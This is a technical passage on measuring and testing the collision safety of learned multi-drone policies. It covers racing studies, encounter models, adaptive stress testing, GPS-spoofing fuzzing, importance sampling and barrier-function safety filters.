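Closeness without contact also varies in severity. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) uses a penetration integral, which adds up how deep an aircraft goes inside the well-clear limits and for how long:

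$$PI = \sum_k \min\!\left(\frac{4000-h_k}{4000},\,\frac{450-z_k}{450}\right)\frac{35-\tau_k}{35}\,\Delta t$$

The sum covers the time steps during the loss of well clear. At step $k$, $h_k$ and $z_k$ are the horizontal and vertical miss distances in feet, $\tau_k$ is the modified tau in seconds, and $\Delta t$ is the step length. An aircraft that spends 20 seconds halfway inside every limit scores $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 5$. The paper treats values below 2 as brief and benign and values above 10 as significant. The integral can't replace the minimum separation because it multiplies depth by duration, and a long, shallow intrusion can score the same as a short, deep one.

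### Completion, deadlock and needless manoeuvres

A drone that never takes off scores well on all these measures, as it does on the collision rate, so the measures need to be reported alongside what the drones accomplished.

The basic measure is the share of missions completed within a stated time. It is also useful to check which missions fail, because caution may affect some destinations more than others. At the end of training, Hao's policies with a proximity penalty reached 93.5 percent of goals, compared with 99.0 percent without it. The loss was concentrated at the far edge of the goal area, where the policies with the penalty reached only 84 percent of goals. For a delivery service, a similar pattern could mean that deliveries to certain addresses fail more often.

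Deadlock is a failure in which drones block each other without touching. A workable definition is that two or more drones that have not reached their goals each move less than half a metre overall in ten seconds, though the exact numbers should suit the aircraft. How long deadlocks last matters as well as how many occur, since a deadlock that lasts until the batteries run low becomes a safety problem.

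A needless manoeuvre is an evasive move in an encounter where the drones would have stayed well clear of each other anyway. Researchers can count these by replaying each encounter with avoidance switched off. Needless manoeuvres waste time and energy, and each one may push a drone into the path of a third drone. In crewed aviation, they also undermine trust. Katz and colleagues describe how TCAS produced more and more nuisance alerts as airspace became busier. This was one reason to develop its successor, ACAS X. Developers also track how often the system reverses its advice, a measure that would suit drones that keep changing direction when they meet.

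A measure of detours should not improve when an aircraft stops early. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* adds the extra distance flown to the distance between the end points of the original and changed paths. Stopping halfway reduces the distance flown but increases the distance between the end points.

A single score that combined all these measures would have the same problem as return. It is better to plot safety against operational impact. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* plots each system's risk ratio against its alert rate. A system with a lower ratio and fewer alerts is better. If a system has a lower ratio but more alerts, somebody has to decide how many extra alerts the added safety is worth.

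### Comparing return with safety during training

Training programs usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. To test whether checkpoints with higher returns also fly more safely, researchers can fly each one from the same starts to the same goals, with the same random disturbances, and record its average return and the independent safety measures.

The following invented results come from eight checkpoints.

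| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Flights with a near collision (%) | 40 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 |

From checkpoint 4 onwards, return and near collisions rise together, with a correlation of +0.94. The policy gains return in this period by flying closer to its neighbours, and the final checkpoint has twice as many near collisions as the fourth. Over all eight checkpoints, the correlation is −0.86, but most of that comes from the start of training, when the policy is learning to fly and nearly everything improves together. The overall correlation therefore does not show that return is a good guide to safety.

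The comparison should therefore focus on the later checkpoints, from which someone would choose a policy to fly. It should also cover several training seeds, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same policy and a few of them can show a pattern by chance.

For a fixed policy, a researcher can also pair every flight that had a near collision with every flight that had none, and count how often the dangerous flight has the lower return. If this happens in about half of the pairs, the return does not distinguish dangerous flights from safe ones.

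Safety measures can also conflict with each other. Hao tested ten checkpoints per training run, each on 20 goals. With the proximity penalty, the median run stopped colliding by the first checkpoint, after 15,000 steps. Without it, the median run took at least 120,000 steps. Measured by collisions alone, the penalty made learning about eight times faster. But at seven of the ten checkpoints, the rate of reaching the goal without a collision did not differ significantly between runs with and without the penalty, because the policies trained with it were more cautious and missed more goals.

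It is reasonable to choose checkpoint 4 based on the table above, but the near-collision rate has then helped to select the policy and is no longer an independent measure of its safety. Part of the problem is that the chosen checkpoint may have scored well by luck, as can happen when choosing the best of several seeds. More test flights reduce this effect.

Choosing policies by a safety measure favours those that exploit the gap between the measure and the danger it stands for, and more flights don't fix this. If a team tries hundreds of reward settings and keeps the policy with the fewest passes within 29 centimetres, it may end up with one that passes at 30. The count is then accurate, but it no longer indicates how much room the drones leave. The more settings a team tries, the more likely it is to find such a policy, even if no individual step looks like cheating.

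A practical solution is to divide the safety measures before training begins. The team can use some freely to compare checkpoints and adjust the reward, and reserve at least one, with a different threshold and new encounters, for testing the chosen policy. If the policy fails and the team changes it in response, the reserved measure has become a development measure too, and the team needs a new one to test the next version.

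ACAS X went through a version of this process. As Katz and colleagues describe, its developers penalized collisions heavily and alerts lightly, and a program calculated the best action for each situation. They judged the system by near mid-air collisions and alert rates in simulated encounters. But they spent 15 months alternating between testing the system on these measures and changing it, so the measures had shaped the final design. Other groups often then evaluate such systems independently. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, also flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary operations, and those flights showed that its traffic alerts and tracking of other aircraft still needed changes.

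## Choosing the test traffic and searching for failures

Near collisions and closest approaches depend on the surrounding traffic as much as collision counts do. For example, a policy that always dodges right is safe among drones that do the same but dangerous among drones that dodge left. A collision rate therefore reflects both the policy and the traffic it was tested in. Geles and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly, because they flew the same racing policies against several kinds of opponent.

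### Five ways to train a racing drone

Their five training methods share a learning algorithm. Four of them differ in whom the drone races during training.

| Method | Opponents during training |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | None, and the drone receives no information about other drones |
| Joint | Three drones that learn at the same time, each with its own network |
| Self-play | Earlier saved versions of the same policy |
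| League | Earlier versions of itself 75 percent of the time, otherwise policies from a fixed pool of 20 |

The league pool contains four single-agent policies, which fly aggressively, and 16 jointly trained policies from various stages of training. The fifth method is league training without the attention encoder, the part of the network that lets a drone process any number of opponents in any order.

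Race completion, the study's main safety measure, is based on how many of the 21 gates (three laps of seven) a drone passes, so a drone that crashes late still gets partial credit. An average of 90 percent could mean that one drone in ten crashed before the first gate or that every drone crashed with two gates left. If only crashes stop a drone, an average of 90 percent means that at least 10 percent of the drones crashed.

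### 64,000 simulated races

For the main comparison, the researchers took four saved policies from each method, drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from these 20 policies, and raced each line-up from 64 starting arrangements. The single-agent policies had the fastest laps, averaging 4.93 seconds, and the most wins, but they failed to finish most of their races. Self-play policies had a completion rate of about 80 percent and averaged 5.06 seconds per lap. League policies had the highest completion rate and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, only 0.03 seconds slower than the single-agent policies.

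Most crashes were collisions between drones. Only the league policies without the encoder hit gates more often than opponents.

These results depend on the mix of opponents. When a reckless drone rams a careful one, both crash, so a line-up with more single-agent drones would lower every method's completion. The mix also favoured league training, because the league's training pool included single-agent and jointly trained policies, both of which flew in the test races. The self-play policies had trained against neither. The races are therefore good evidence that practice against varied opponents helps against opponents of those kinds, but weaker evidence about traffic that is new to all five methods.

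### Training partners and copies

Geles and colleagues also raced each policy against copies of itself, in groups of up to eight. The choice of traffic made a big difference to the results for joint and league training.

| Policy | Traffic | Race completion |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained | Its three training partners | Almost no collisions |
| Jointly trained | Three copies of itself | About 60% |
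| League | Three copies of itself | About 90% |
| League | Seven copies of itself | 56% |

The jointly trained drones had each learned a different racing line, and the four lines kept them apart. Because each drone always trained with the same three partners, it never had to deal with another drone on its line. When four copies of one policy raced, they all tried to fly the same line.

In a test with the original partners, the system would have looked almost perfectly safe. But an operator would probably load one policy onto every drone, because that is simpler to maintain, and would then get the 60 percent figure.

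Self-play also reached about 90 percent with four drones, the number used in training, but fell behind league training in larger groups. League training dropped to 56 percent with eight drones, so at least 44 percent of them crashed. The paper describes this as maintaining competitive performance at twice the training number. The result is better than the alternatives, but no operator could accept that crash rate.

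Averaged over all group sizes, the league policies crashed in 23 percent of cases and the single-agent policies in 78 percent. This reduction is larger than the 50 percent in the paper's abstract, but the single-agent policies are a weak baseline because they could not perceive their opponents. In four-drone races, they had an 85 percent probability of colliding at the first gate. The jointly trained policies are a more useful baseline because they received the same information about opponents as the league policies.

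### How much the proximity coefficient changes

The reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress towards the next gate. It also contains a proximity penalty, which applies when the nearest opponent is within 20 centimetres:

$$r^{\text{prox}}_t = -(\lambda_4 v + 1)\,e^{-7(d-0.1)/0.1}$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed in metres per second, $d$ is the distance to the opponent in metres, and $\lambda_4$ is the proximity coefficient, which the researchers set to 0.01. At 20 metres per second, the penalty is about 0.001 per step at 20 centimetres, 0.04 at 15 centimetres, and 1.2 at 10 centimetres, where the simulator registers a collision. Setting $\lambda_4$ to zero stops the penalty from growing with speed but doesn't remove it.

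Most of the deterrent against collisions comes from ending the episode, not from the collision penalty. Hitting another drone at 20 metres per second incurs a penalty of about 1.2 points if the speed term has no further scaling, which equals the reward for 1.2 metres of progress. Nine out of ten contacts between drones also end the race, and the drone then loses its reward for future progress. A drone flying at 15 metres per second earns 0.3 points per step at 50 steps per second, so with a discount factor of 0.985 that future progress is worth $0.3/0.015 = 20$ points.

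The reward for race position is small by comparison. Moving up one place among four drones adds 0.0025 points per step, or about 0.17 points in total, which would justify a collision risk of less than 1 percent.

In the supplement, Geles and colleagues trained league policies with coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and raced each policy against three copies of itself. Larger coefficients made the drones safer and slower. At 0.01, the drones completed just over 89 percent of the race. In the plot, all four settings fall within roughly 80 to 95 percent completion and 4.95 to 4.99 seconds per lap, so changing the coefficient from 0 to 1 moved completion by about 15 percentage points at most. Adding four more drones without changing the reward reduced completion by about 34 points.

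### Nine races against a champion

The paper's abstract claims that training with diverse artificial opponents leads to "safer human interaction". The evidence is nine real races against Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion.

| Race | Drone flights | Drones' completion | Pilot's flights | Pilot's completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot against one drone | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53% |
| Pilot against three drones | 12 | 92% | 4 | 58% |
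| Four drones, no pilot | 12 | 91% | – | – |

In one of the five one-on-one races, the drone and the pilot's quadrotor touched in mid-air. The drone flew on, so the drones' completion in those races is still 100 percent. The study's main safety measure therefore did not capture the event most relevant to the claim about humans. No drone touched the pilot's quadrotor in the four races with three drones, although two of the drones collided with each other in one of them. One contact in nine races is compatible with a true rate between 0.3 and 48 percent per race.

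Calling the league policy safer also requires comparing it with other policies. The reported human races involve only the league policy, so they can't show whether a jointly trained or self-play policy would have had more contacts with the pilot.

Schaepper's low completion rate is not a fair baseline either. He completed all ten of his solo flights, but in the races he usually trailed the autonomous drones and took growing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. A drone in front has little opportunity to hit one behind it. Geles and colleagues note that in earlier one-on-one races, the risk of collision effectively vanished once the autonomous drone took the lead. The autonomous drones also received everyone's position from the motion-capture system, while Schaepper had only the view from his quadrotor's camera.

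The races show that a policy trained entirely in simulation can share a track with an expert it had not encountered before, usually without contact. But the expert was a skilled pilot who knew the track and flew the same type of quadrotor, so the races don't establish that the policy is safe around people in general.

### Larger groups in the same room

In the racing results, both the number of drones and which drones are flying change. Batra and colleagues' scaling experiment started from a policy trained with eight drones and changed only the number of drones. The table shows each collision rate from that experiment divided by the number of other drones present.

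| Drones | Collisions per minute per drone | The same, per 100 other drones | After further training | The same, per 100 other drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 2.9 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 48 | 2.43 | 5.2 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 5.36 | 8.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 128 | 8.63 | 6.8 | 1.37 | 1.1 |

If the drones avoided each other equally well at every group size, a drone's collision rate would rise roughly in proportion to the number of other drones, and the rate per 100 other drones would stay roughly constant. Without further training, the rate per 100 other drones rose 14-fold between 16 and 64 drones, so the policy was much worse at avoiding each drone in the larger group.

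After further training, the rate stays at about 0.5 from 16 to 64 drones, so most of the remaining increase in collisions comes from the extra traffic. The rate doubles at 128 drones, where chains of collisions are common. The further training took about four hours, a fifth as long as the original training.

The larger groups were also worse at reaching their goals. The average distance to the goal grew from 0.42 metres with eight drones to 4.32 metres with 128, and further training reduced the 128-drone figure only to 3.05 metres. The paper describes only one size of room, so adding drones also made the traffic denser. A test for an outdoor fleet should vary the number of drones and the size of the airspace separately, because 100 drones over a city may be easier to handle than ten at one landing site.

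### The traffic a test set needs

A policy will usually meet several kinds of traffic in service, and each can expose a different weakness.

| Traffic | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | Drones that make the same choice at the same moment, such as two that both wait or both enter a gap |
| Drones from other training runs or methods | Avoidance that relies on habits shared only by training partners |
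| Drones with conventional planners | Wrong guesses about neighbours that fly more slowly, keep larger gaps or stop |
| Aircraft that don't cooperate | Avoidance that works only if the other aircraft does half the work |
| People piloting aircraft or moving below | Poor responses to delays, hesitation and sudden changes of mind |
| Silent or failed neighbours | Reliance on position data that is missing, frozen or false |

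In the real flights of Batra and colleagues, drones using the conventional method flew more slowly and stayed mostly at one height, while drones using the learned policy moved in all three dimensions. A policy that has flown only with copies of itself may rely on a neighbour to climb out of the way, even when that neighbour rarely climbs.

Traffic that doesn't cooperate matters because drones trained together tend to share the avoidance. If two drones meet head-on and each moves half a metre to its right, their centres pass a metre apart. If only one moves, the distance is half a metre, which may not be enough. The simplest test is to have some aircraft fly straight through the group without reacting. Batra and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a sphere of random size and speed crossed the formation at random angles, but the policy had trained with such spheres.

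Policies can fail badly when position data is false. The policy that Panda and colleagues adapted to cope with falsified satellite navigation completed 99 to 100 percent of simulated missions under a constant false signal. The best existing method designed for robustness completed 20 to 24 percent, fewer than an ordinary policy without that design. Training against one kind of disturbance evidently doesn't guarantee protection against another. The test set needs to include the faults that the operator expects, including a neighbour that stops transmitting and one that keeps transmitting its last position while it drifts away.

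The tasks need to vary as well as the traffic, as the lower success rates in Huang and colleagues' unseen scenarios showed.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of traffic. To predict a rate in service, an operator can then weight them:

$$\lambda = \sum_k h_k\,\lambda_k$$

where $h_k$ is the share of flight hours spent in traffic of kind $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the collision rate in that traffic. Suppose a fleet spends 99 percent of its hours among its own drones, with one collision per 100,000 hours, and 1 percent near aircraft that don't cooperate, with one per 1,000 hours. Each kind of traffic then contributes about half of all collisions. A test that left out the rare traffic would underestimate the total by half.

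### Encounter models from recorded traffic

Aviation researchers generate realistic traffic with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. Katz and colleagues report that researchers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

The researchers first find the moments when two aircraft came close and extract variables such as altitude, speed, and turn and climb rates. They then fit one probability distribution to all these variables together, because they depend on each other. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce many encounters that never happen.

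To create an encounter, the model draws a starting situation for both aircraft and then moves them forward step by step, with each step depending on the last. It generates the two paths jointly if the aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, since the controller's instructions link them, and independently if they are flying by sight without a controller.

Researchers have built such models for small drones, hobby drones, helicopter ambulances, gliders and balloons, among others. They rely on expert judgement for types of aircraft that are too new to have many records.

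Most encounter models describe pairs of aircraft, so using them to test a fleet of learned drones won't produce the eight-drone crowds in which the racing policies failed. Recorded or independently generated aircraft also don't react to the drone under test, whereas real pilots and other drones will. An operator could use encounter models for outside aircraft and run the actual software of the fleet's other drones in the same simulation.

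### Searching for the most likely failure

Even with realistic traffic, random testing may take too long. Katz and colleagues note that estimating a near-collision probability of one in a billion requires billions of simulated encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead used reinforcement learning to search for failures directly.

In adaptive stress testing, the system under test stays fixed while a search program chooses the disturbances around it, such as wind, sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. The search program has its own reward:

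$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end, if a failure has occurred} \\ -d & \text{at the end, if no failure has occurred} \\ \log p(x_t) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance $x_t$ according to the encounter model. The distance term guides the search before it finds a failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. The logarithm favours likely disturbances over unlikely ones. Without it, the search would tend to return useless failures, since almost any aircraft can cause a collision by swerving into another at the last second.

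Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X. They had only a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so the search controlled the simulator's random seeds. A seed determines one step's random disturbance, and replaying the same sequence of seeds recreates the same encounter. The search works as follows:

1. It resets the simulator to a fixed starting situation for the two aircraft.
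2. At each point it has visited before, it either tries a new seed or reuses an earlier one. It limits the number of new seeds to $0.5N^{0.85}$, where $N$ is the number of visits, so a point visited 100 times has about 25 seeds to choose from.
3. When it reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. $Q$ is the average return after that seed, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has seldom tried.
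4. When it reaches a point it hasn't visited before, it adds the point to its records and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
5. It adds up the rewards, updates $Q$ for every recorded choice on that path, and saves the path if its return is the highest so far.
6. It repeats the process 2,000 times and returns the best path.

This search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 starting situations. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none.

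The failures usually had several causes. In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below.

A separate search with three aircraft found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations, including a failure that no two-aircraft test could reveal. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. In this failure, all three then received the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. A learned policy that was trained mostly with one nearby drone could have a similar weakness.

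The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched 2,700 starting situations for near collisions that occurred with only one of them. From 10 of these situations, they found near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, and from 22, near collisions that occurred only with TCAS. After retraining a policy, a drone team could search the same way for encounters that the old policy handled and the new one doesn't.

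### Fuzzing a drone swarm

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which one program feeds another many altered inputs and checks for failures. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) applied it to simulated groups of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones used conventional control rules, but the method doesn't require them.

In the main test, the drones had to fly 233.5 metres and avoid one obstacle on the way. Without interference, no mission had a collision. The fuzzer then shifted one drone's satellite-based position reading by 5 or 10 metres, an error small enough for many detection methods to ignore, and searched for cases where this made a different drone crash.

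This works because the control rules balance reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the group together. When the affected drone appears to drift away, the rule for keeping together pulls its neighbours after it. If this pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle, a neighbour flies into it. The conflict resembles a reward in which progress outweighs a collision, except that here the designers set the weights directly.

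The fuzzer first flies the mission without the false signal. It uses the recorded paths to estimate which drones influence each other most and which come closest to the obstacle. It then adjusts when the false signal starts and how long it lasts. The neighbour hits the obstacle at some intermediate signal length, because a shorter signal leaves it passing on its original side and a longer one moves it to the other side.

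With five drones and a 10-metre shift, the fuzzer's guided search caused a collision in 49 of 100 missions, compared with 8 percent for a random search. With 15 drones, the guided search caused a collision in 74 percent, probably because a denser group leaves less room to avoid the obstacle.

The same fuzzer found nothing when Yao and colleagues applied it to a second set of control rules. They then built an improved version, which found failures, including collisions and drones that stopped making progress, in an average of 60.2 and 86.5 percent of missions with the two sets of rules. With only the first fuzzer, the second set of rules would have appeared resistant to this fault.

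Similar tools exist for learned policies. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including MDPFuzz, which searches for dangerous states, and Gimitest, which can test groups of policies in common simulators.

### Why a find rate is not a collision rate

Yao and colleagues ran five-drone missions with the same drones and control rules each time. The failure rate was 0 percent with no added fault, 8 percent with a random fault and 49 percent with a fault chosen by their fuzzer. The 49 percent measures how often the fuzzer succeeds within its time limit, not how often such drones would crash in service, where a false signal of exactly the wrong length may be extremely rare.

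The gap was even larger in a driving study, *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Its search produced collisions in 85 percent of episodes, while ordinary simulated driving produced none.

For ACAS X, the search by Lee and colleagues found a near collision from 18 percent of starting situations. In almost six million random encounters from the same encounter model, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 0.017 percent, about a thousandth of that figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the search looks for any plausible sequence of events that leads from a starting situation to a near collision, while the random test measures how often one happens.

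Counting the failures doesn't show how likely failure is either, because many may be versions of the same one. In the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, the search found 28 failing paths for ACAS X, but they came from only 10 starting situations. Calculating the probability of failure requires adding up the probability density over all failing paths, not just taking the density of one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that a search usually covers only some of these paths.

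A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 starting situations were safe or whether the search had missed a failure. Finding nothing is more reassuring when the search is stronger, so a team that makes a safety claim should report which search it used, how long the search ran, and whether it could find failures the team had planted.

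### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines the efficiency of a search with the ability to estimate a rate. It deliberately generates dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, then gives each one less weight in the result. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an encounter in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

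where $I_i$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. An encounter that the test generates 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, provided that the test can generate every encounter that real traffic can.

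Choosing the test traffic could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. With $n$ ordinary random tests, the relative error in estimating a small failure probability $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), measuring a probability of one in a thousand to within 1 percent takes ten million samples.

An invented example shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose tight crossings make up one in 1,000 real encounters but half of the 2,000 test encounters. The policy fails in 100 of the 1,000 tight crossings and in none of the 1,000 ordinary encounters.

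| Encounter | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight crossing | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 5 percent, and the weighted estimate is $0.2/2{,}000$, or 0.01 percent. If one ordinary encounter had also failed, the estimate would have been 0.11 percent, 11 times as high. That failure would count for more than all 100 failures in tight crossings, because ordinary encounters are much more common in real traffic.

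The method is therefore least reliable when designers are wrong about where the danger lies. If they concentrate the test on tight crossings and the policy has an unknown weakness in ordinary traffic, most test runs will miss it and produce too low an estimate. The ideal test would generate only failures, in their true proportions, but designing it requires already knowing the answer. Katz and colleagues describe a method that starts from a rough guess and shifts the test towards the failures it finds. It makes sense to keep some ordinary encounters in the test throughout.

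Long flights make the weights less stable. If a test changes the probability of a random disturbance at every step, the flight's weight is the product of the ratios from all the steps. A ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,500 steps gives a weight of about 0.0000003. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) addresses sequences of disturbances by making the choice of each one depend on the current situation. For a drone fleet, it may be easier to change only a few quantities, such as the angle at which two drones meet or when a neighbour fails.

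The result is a failure probability per encounter, which the operator must multiply by the number of encounters per hour to get a failure rate per flight hour. At two encounters per hour, a probability of 0.01 percent means one failure every 5,000 flight hours on average. Simulation can provide the number of encounters only if somebody has measured the traffic where the fleet will fly.

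## Testing the complete system: safety filters, sensors and real flight

A failure rate from simulation describes the software and sensor data used in that simulation, and the real aircraft usually differs in both. Batra and colleagues flew a much smaller network than the one they had scored. In other projects, a conventional controller turns the policy's commands into motor thrusts, cameras around the room supply the positions, or a safety filter overrides dangerous commands. A collision count from real flights measures how all these parts perform together, so it no longer applies once the policy runs on an aircraft with a different filter or different sensors.

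The filter needs the closest attention because it exists to prevent the events that the collision count records.

### How a filter changes a command

Constrained training limits the average number of collisions, whereas a safety filter checks every command just before the drone executes it. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the drones are safe and zero at the edge of safety. For two drones,

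$$h = \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert - D$$

where $D$ is the distance they must keep. The filter allows $h$ to shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left:

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the condition always holds, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. Since $-\dot h$ is the closing speed $w$, the condition is a speed limit, $w \le \alpha h$, that decreases as the drones approach each other.

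Suppose that $D$ is 0.5 metres, $\alpha$ is 2 per second, and two drones 1 metre apart fly straight at each other at 1 metre per second each. Then $h$ is 0.5 metres, the highest permitted closing speed is 1 metre per second, and the actual closing speed is 2 metres per second. The filter makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that satisfies the condition. This splits the excess equally, so each drone slows to 0.5 metres per second. The filter would leave any sideways motion unchanged, because it doesn't affect the closing speed.

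Real quadrotors can't change speed instantly, so the filter has to limit acceleration. Applying the same rule twice gives

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \ge 0$$

With both constants at 2, the drones in the example would have to reduce their closing speed by $4 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 6$ metres per second every second, or 3 for each drone. If their motors can't do that, no command satisfies the condition, and the filter should have started braking them earlier. The barrier used by Chiu and colleagues accounts for this by including the drones' maximum acceleration.

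The signs in a published filter are worth checking. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines a vector from the drone to the nearest obstacle. With that definition, the printed condition would require the drone to accelerate towards the obstacle. Reversing the vector corrects the formula, and the paper's results suggest that the program uses the correct direction.

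### When several conditions conflict

A filter that works for every pair of drones can still fail for three. Suppose three drones are in a corridor too narrow for swerving. The middle one hovers, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 1 metre per second, each 1.3 metres away from it. All three can accelerate or brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and they must stay at least 0.5 metres apart.

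Each pair is safe on its own. If the middle drone backs away from one neighbour while that neighbour brakes, the gap shrinks by only 0.5 metres. The outer two would also stop 0.6 metres apart if nothing were between them. But the middle drone can't back away from both. If it stays still, each outer drone travels a metre before stopping 0.3 metres from it. Moving either way makes one of the gaps smaller.

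Researchers call such a position a leaky corner. Finding all of them would require a separate calculation for every combination of aircraft, which quickly becomes impractical. A filter therefore needs a rule for cases in which no command is admissible:

- Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, let their filter violate a condition at a high cost in the calculation. It always returns a command, but the command may only be the least bad one.
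- Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SIGN*, try up to five corrections, then set the forward speed to zero and turn the drone on the spot. This suits a drone that flies at 0.25 metres per second.
- Chiu and colleagues use their filter only during training, and penalise the policy for getting into positions where the filter has no solution.

An aircraft that needs forward speed to stay in the air can't use the stopping rule, so it has to avoid leaky corners.

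### Layered safety

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, train a policy to avoid these positions and use a filter to handle encounters between two drones. In flight, the policy proposes a command, a second module picks the most urgent neighbour, and the filter applies the condition for that neighbour only.

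Their barrier comes from reachability analysis. For every relative position and velocity of two aircraft, a program computes in advance the closest they would come if both did their best to avoid each other. The barrier is that distance minus the required separation. Both aircraft solve the same two-aircraft problem, and each carries out its own part of the solution. This works if each is the other's most urgent neighbour. If aircraft A's most urgent neighbour is B, but B's is C, B may not make the move that A's calculation assumes.

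The reward contains no penalty for breaking the safety distance. It has a conflict penalty that applies only when at least two other drones are within a conflict range $r_c$:

$$C_i = \sum_{j:\,d_{ij}<r_c} (r_c - d_{ij})\,\max\!\left(0,\, -\mathbf{p}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance to drone $j$, and $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{ij}$ are its relative position and velocity. The last factor is zero unless the drones are getting closer. A close pass by a single neighbour incurs no penalty, because the filter can handle it. Choi and colleagues argue that penalising violations directly tends to make policies needlessly cautious.

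For the same reason, training starts without a filter or a penalty. Halfway through, the program switches the filter on and gradually increases the safety distance from zero to its final value.

For the Crazyflies, the safety distance is 0.5 metres and the conflict range is 1 metre, beyond which a drone should by definition be able to stay safe whatever the other one does. But if two drones are 1 metre apart and flying head-on at their top speed of 1 metre per second each, they can't stay 0.5 metres apart even if both brake and swerve. The published range fits their normal speed of 0.5 metres per second better.

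In simulation, Choi and colleagues compared nine training methods, with 100 episodes per method in each scenario. These are five of the results for six drones that each had to pass three waypoints. A conflict here means at least two other drones were within the conflict range.

| Training | Waypoints reached | Travel time (s) | Time in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 2.11 | 29.2 | 21.9% |
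| Filter, no safety penalty | 2.33 | 28.5 | 16.9% |
| Filter, penalty for breaking the safety distance | 2.27 | 28.9 | 17.0% |
| Filter, penalty for each correction by the filter | 1.74 | 31.3 | 6.9% |
| Filter, conflict penalty | 2.42 | 28.6 | 15.1% |

The policy trained with the conflict penalty reached the most waypoints, but its advantage over the policy trained with the filter alone was small. In a third scenario, which copied the layout of the real flights, the filter-only policy was slightly faster and reached slightly more waypoints. The policy penalized for every filter correction had the fewest conflicts but also reached the fewest waypoints.

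The table has no column for collisions because the filter was on in every test. Apart from drones that started too close together, no drone broke the safety distance under any of the nine policies, including the one trained without any safety measure. A collision count therefore couldn't have distinguished that policy from the others.

Choi and colleagues also compared their layered system with DG-PPO, a method that learns its barrier function during training, and with a conventional hand-designed barrier. With four drones, all three methods had almost no near collisions. With eight drones changing places between two lines, drones were closer than the safety distance in 9.1 percent of the recorded data with DG-PPO, 8.8 percent with the conventional barrier and none with the layered system. DG-PPO had a harder task because it used no model of the drones' motion. The layered system had no violations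 in 25 episodes, but a sample of that size is still compatible with violations in up to 11 percent of episodes.

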